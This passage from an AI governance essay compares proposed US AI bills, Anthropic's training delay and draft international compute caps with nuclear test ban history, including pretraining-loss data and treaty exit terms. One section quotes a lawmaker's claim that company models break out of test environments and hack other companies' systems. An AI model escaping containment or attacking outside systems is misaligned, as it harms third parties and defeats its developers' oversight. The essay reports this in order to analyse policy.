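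Senator Bernie Sanders proposed broader limits in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. This would not prohibit any experiment, but researchers would eventually run short of computing power.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would restrict research itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban developing superintelligence as well as deploying it, so a laboratory could not escape the ban by keeping a model private. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would also cover systems that someone could easily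 modify to have such abilities.

The first part of this definition is much broader than MIRI's, which requires a system able to destroy humanity. It could cover models that companies already sell, depending on how a regulator read "broad range". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency, had rules and a review process ready. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent the development of superintelligence elsewhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

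Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but the SAFE draft would also put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal deployment. It would therefore cover some pre-release work that the European Act does not cover.

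The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI's decisions would therefore largely determine how much research remained unrestricted.

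Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, and companies could meanwhile continue most of the research that the draft would later regulate. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately. The text may also change. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert comments and working with the relevant committees. Maloy, whose support makes the bill bipartisan, stressed that the bill left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

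### Anthropic's delay

Companies can also restrain themselves. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. It would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and smaller-scale research would continue.

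Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The wait applies to capabilities research, so staff can seemingly use the new model for safety work at once. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days in a law that would bind every frontier company.

The effect depends largely on what the smaller-scale research includes. Developers commonly test new methods on small models before committing to a large run, so a team could spend the six weeks improving its plan for the delayed model. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project used modelling to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The continued research may not be the main reason this figure is so low, since six weeks is short and other companies did not have to stop.

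### The exemptions compared

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Who decides what qualifies | Who checks | Origin of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale and use of AI | Scientific research, work before release, military and national security use | Developers at first, then regulators and courts | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | Military use in the first draft; member governments added the rest |
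| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Small runs, research on specific applications, approved exceptions | The coalition's technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Inspectors, domestic agencies and intelligence services | Original design |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | No research; it requires reports and audits | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Nobody needs to, since revenue settles it | Licensed auditors | Original design |
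| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying superintelligence; advanced development during the pause | Other advanced AI, once rules are ready | The new regulator | The new regulator | Original design |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Deployment of frontier models, inside or outside the company; possibly the pace of development | Models below the frontier | The Commerce Department and CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | Original design, still open to comment |
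| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic | Nobody has a legal duty to | Original design |

Only the European exclusions have been through full legislative negotiations, so most of the concessions that opponents of the American bills might demand are still to come.

### Objections that the exemptions are too wide

Critics of exemptions for pre-release work argue that AI can do harm before anyone sells it. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A nuclear experiment below a test ban's legal limit does not damage anyone else's property, but an AI system under test can if it is connected to the internet, even if its developer did not intend it.

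Safety groups have asked Congress to close this gap. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", and for mandatory, independent audits. Their case is strong for the most capable models, because a company can get much of a model's value by using it for its own research. It is weaker for small experiments, where an audit could cost more than any plausible harm.

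Exemptions based on purpose are also easy to abuse, because an inspector can count chips and estimate how much computation they have done, but the same training run may serve a medical project, a safety study or a commercial product. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by requiring approval before a large run, whereas under the European Act a developer can start work and defend its reading of the exclusion later.

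### Objections that they are too narrow

A narrow exemption could stop the research that would make AI safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had teams trying to automate alignment research with AI, and a long ban on training would deny researchers more capable models that might do that work better. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, or might themselves be misaligned, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. These are good reasons not to rely on automating alignment research, but they do not make the lost research worthless. The disagreement depends on how much safety researchers can still learn from existing models.

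Restrictions could also delay useful products. Amodei, who began as a biologist, supports slowing frontier AI development but still expects AI to bring great advances in medicine. The MIRI draft protects medical research that uses specialised models, but a doctor or chemist may benefit just as much from a better general model. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up beneficial capabilities. They describe restricting research as "normally a bad idea" and defend it only because they consider the alternative so dangerous.

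Another objection to any monitoring of scientists is that interviews, employment checks and bans on teaching could give a government tools to use against people it dislikes. Scher and colleagues answer that a private company with a superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that narrow authority and shared control would limit abuse. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise a constitutional question. American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a rule violates freedom of speech.

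## Applying the test ban record to limits on AI development

If an American president submitted an international agreement to limit AI as a treaty, it would need 67 votes in a full Senate, as the test bans did. The people able to block it would probably ask for promises in return for their support. Nobody has negotiated such an agreement, so the package below is hypothetical and adapts each promise attached to the test bans.

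Suppose the United States, its NATO allies and China cap the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. The cap lasts five years, and international inspectors visit large data centres to check compliance. Research that stays below the cap remains legal, as underground testing did under the 1963 treaty.

### A safeguards package for AI

| Test ban safeguard | Promise in the AI package | Who would probably demand it |
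|---|---|---|
| Permitted research | Companies and universities may keep looking for better training methods under the cap | AI companies, and senators from states where they employ many people |
| Funded laboratories | Public money and computing time for research on making AI safe | Safety researchers, national laboratories and companies with spare chips |
| Readiness to resume | Enough chips, engineers and stored model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to restart large runs within 60 days | The armed services, and senators who expect China to cheat |
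| Monitoring | More analysts, and research into tracing chips and finding hidden data centres | The Senate's intelligence committee |
| Intelligence | A closer watch on AI work in countries outside the agreement | The intelligence committee and the armed services |
| Exit | A yearly report on whether the cap still serves American interests, and a president prepared to leave if it does not | Senators who distrust long commitments |

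The promise to permit research is the most dangerous of these, because it could erode the limit it helps to get ratified. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a different cap, on how well models may predict text, but one of their main worries applies here too. If companies keep finding better training methods that they cannot yet use at full scale, they build up unused progress, which the paper calls an overhang. A company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to end, could then catch up very quickly. Spies could also steal the methods.

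Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because it gains time and governments might lift it gradually or never. They would much prefer a cap that also restricted research into training methods. But a senator who had voted for the treaty because research would stay unrestricted would see such a restriction as a broken promise.

Money for safety research would be easier to defend. It would be the counterpart of stockpile stewardship, paying researchers to study and improve existing models. However, safety research can also make AI more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase overall risk by encouraging competing developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. An enforced cap would weaken this effect by ruling out the largest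 new systems, but would not remove it, because a company with promising safety results would have a good argument for lifting the cap early.

Staying ready to resume large AI training runs would cost the government little. The United States let its nuclear testing capability decay partly because specialized equipment, such as the cranes that lower bombs down shafts, had no other use. AI companies have other uses for nearly everything a large training run requires. They would still use their chips to run existing models for customers and keep engineers to improve their products.

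The ability to resume quickly also makes the agreement easy to break. The official lead time for an American nuclear test is 36 months. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, puts outside estimates for the largest training runs at three to four months, and a company that already had the chips, code and data could start one almost at once. Other countries would know this and would keep their own chips ready. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions proposals under which each country would hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could withhold them to halt development. Such keys would make cheating much harder, but senators would have to give up the United States' ability to resume quickly.

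American agencies could look for hidden data centres by tracing chip sales and electricity use, but they would need someone inside a known data centre to learn what it was computing. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, recently tried something similar with a willing company, Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research there and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers.

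A government inspector would have legal powers that METR lacked, but rivals could still learn how to train better models from the evidence used to check a company's compliance. Intelligence work carries a similar risk, because an agency that finds out how a foreign laboratory trains its models also learns how to train such models itself. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even wartime security would not keep rival AI teams far behind.

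### How an agreement would end

A promise to leave an agreement if necessary depends on the agreement's exit terms. In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke surveyed those terms in eight treaties or treaty regimes, including the ones on missile defence, biological weapons and the ozone layer, but no test ban. None of them specifies what success would end the treaty. Their exit terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

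Finke then rated seven approaches to relaxing a cap on computation as low, medium or high on four criteria: how well each would track the real danger, how easily countries could verify that it was time to relax the cap, how much freedom it would leave them, and whether it had worked in earlier treaties. A fixed expiry date scores high on verification and precedent but low on tracking the danger. Waiting for enough progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the danger best, but countries might not agree on how much is enough. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he gives most weight to tracking the danger and least to precedent.

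Finke's recommendation combines several of these approaches. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any country could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a member that saw an outsider start building one would have time to leave and stay ahead.

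A five-year term would meet Henry Kissinger's 1999 objection to a test ban of unlimited duration. It might not win many votes, since President Carter's three-year limit did not win over the opponents of his test ban. Finke acknowledges that with an expiry date, developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and companies would lobby governments over renewal. A country could apparently end the agreement by refusing to accept any conditions.

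The four months' notice of withdrawal falls between the LTBT's 90 days and the CTBT's six months, but it would matter more than either. Preparing an American nuclear test now takes longer than the notice period, whereas a company with its chips already running could be ready well before four months were up. A longer notice period would therefore delay the company.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI joined. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and set a minimum term of about 14 years. Japan gave notice as soon as the treaty allowed. This is some support for a fixed term, but it also suggests that countries may not renew the treaty when the term ends.

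### What the pretraining-loss data show

A nuclear test is a single event that monitors on another continent can often detect. A large training run is also hard to hide completely, because it occupies a great many chips for months. But AI can improve through better methods, better data and running existing models for longer. The value of a cap on training depends on how much these can improve AI without larger runs.

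On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards, under which companies would agree not to cross certain levels of loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone.

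Two days later METR published an analysis of the 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures, all from the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten.

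This shows how quickly a numerical limit can go out of date. A negotiator who extended the old trend would have expected the loss to fall by 0.11 over a five-year agreement, but at the new rate that drop takes about eight and a half months.

The analysis does not show that capability can rise without large training runs, because pretraining is itself a large run. The curve also does not identify the cause of the acceleration. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. He calls this the hypothesis to beat but does not claim to know it is true. If he is right, the jump is an example of the overhang that worries Larsen and colleagues, since it shows how fast a company can advance when it uses saved-up progress.

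The data are also limited to one company and a small sample of text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though the blog doubts it. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a faster but less distinct fall there in 2026, and the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

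Broader indices of model capabilities show no matching break. METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and improvement in this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes.

### Progress that a cap might miss

OpenAI's progress while its pretraining loss hardly changed is better evidence that a limit on pretraining would leave a gap. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came after pretraining.

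Anthropic's chief science officer makes the same objection to a limit based on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives the scores he cites from Anthropic's internal index of capability:

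| OpenAI model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects such a limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) left a similar loophole, since the laboratories could develop most of the weapons they wanted by testing underground.

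A cap on training computation would work better here than a cap on loss, because large-scale reinforcement learning also needs many chips. But it would still miss progress that comes from using more computation to run a finished model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began improving faster at about the time developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computation to run their models.

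METR's assessment of Anthropic bears more directly on research. According to Lorica, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic kept carrying out large training runs throughout, so the study cannot show what research would achieve under a cap.

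Small experiments can reveal large gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of what the MIRI draft would let anyone use unreported. At that scale, better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Restricting research into training methods would therefore miss the larger source of progress unless it also covered work on data.

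According to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026), many new methods help little in small runs but much more in large ones. If so, a cap on the size of training runs would make it hard for researchers to find out which methods help most, and would therefore slow research as well as training.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates close to the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a training run at the cap after five years would be equivalent to one using about 240 times as much computation today. Even if the cap slowed the gain to a doubling each year, it would be equivalent to one using 32 times as much. A cap on computation can therefore slow AI development but, as Finke says, would not pause it.

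### Companies with products to sell

The American nuclear weapons laboratories worked for the government, which could pay them to do other work, whereas AI companies sell products and answer to investors. A programme like stewardship could keep the companies' safety researchers employed, but it would not replace the revenue the companies expected from a better model. The companies would also have a strong reason to look for ways around the rules. Finke expects them to work hard to meet any condition for lifting the limits, whatever its purpose.

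A limit on loss would be especially easy to get around. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they read the training code and data. The weapons laboratories had no comparable way to make an explosion look smaller than it was, although a country could muffle one in a cavity.

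On the other hand, some AI executives have asked for limits, whereas Livermore's director testified against the 1963 treaty. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Their support is encouraging, but they give up little by voicing it until a binding limit exists.

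### The case for using the nuclear record

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that explicitly draws on the nuclear domain to advise on AI governance, and reviewed 43 studies. Her four categories are the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. They do not include the bargains that governments strike at home to get treaties approved.

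Hatz concludes that the comparison can help even though the technologies differ greatly. It provides concepts for describing rivalry, such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid approaches that have failed. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to a cap that froze an American lead in AI.

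Her selection of studies probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is. She included studies that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and excluded those that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Many of the people who reject the comparison probably wrote studies of the kind she excluded. She still reports their objections, and her argument that differences can be instructive does not depend on how many researchers agree.

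The test ban record is most useful for understanding the politics of approving limits on AI. Few senators could judge a training run themselves, so they would look for an endorser. By the logic of Kreps and colleagues' model, the most persuasive endorser would be a senator who was hawkish on China and understood the technology, because that senator would have much to lose if China cheated. A senator who had long wanted to slow AI would reassure fewer colleagues. Company endorsements would be harder to interpret, because a cap might let a weaker company catch up and spare a stronger one an expensive race.

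Stewardship funded a substitute for nuclear testing by paying for work that did not require explosions. A similar programme for AI should pay for research on existing models without making anyone's budget depend on building larger ones. Funding AI safety before a treaty passes would reduce the money's bargaining value, a problem that also arose in 1999, when Congress was already paying for stewardship before the Senate voted. But withholding the money until a treaty passes would delay research that the country needs with or without one.

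Vague promises are the easiest mistake to avoid. President Kennedy's promise of readiness, which had no deadline, lasted about six years. A safeguards package for AI limits could specify how many inspectors the government would hire, by what date, and how much computing time safety researchers would receive. It could also adapt the yearly rehearsal that Barry Hannah proposed for nuclear testers. To test its monitoring directly, the government could carry out a training run just below the cap at an undisclosed American site and see whether its own analysts found it.

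### The case that it misleads

The biggest difference is that AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The Senate took sixteen years to approve the TTBT, and the laboratory directors in 1999 expected to wait between 5 and 20 years for their main tools. If an AI agreement spent even two years in negotiations and hearings, its cap might no longer restrain anything dangerous by the time of the vote. The measurable promises above could also go out of date, since a number of inspectors or chips that is sensible when agreed could be wrong within a year.

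Stewardship was also an easier task than AI safety research. Scientists had to preserve weapons that already worked, and they could check their calculations against data from more than 1,000 tests. Safety researchers need methods for controlling systems that nobody has built yet. If the heads of AI companies had to certify each year that their models were safe, as the laboratory directors do for warheads, they would have much less evidence than the directors have.

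Verification may be more manageable than these differences suggest. In a study that Hatz reviews, Baker argues that inspectors who focus on chips could reduce the problem to a level of difficulty that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. Focusing on chips would help with large data centres, but not much with research on small clusters or ideas that scientists carry in their heads.

There is also less agreement about the dangers of AI than there was about those of nuclear weapons. The destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima, and by 1963 fallout had given the public its own reason to want a treaty. Hatz finds no comparable consensus on the risks of AI. A safeguards package can reassure senators who already see some benefit in a limit, but it gives the others no reason to want one. Voters also gave up nothing they used under the test bans, whereas a cap on AI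 would delay improvements to products that many of them rely on at work.
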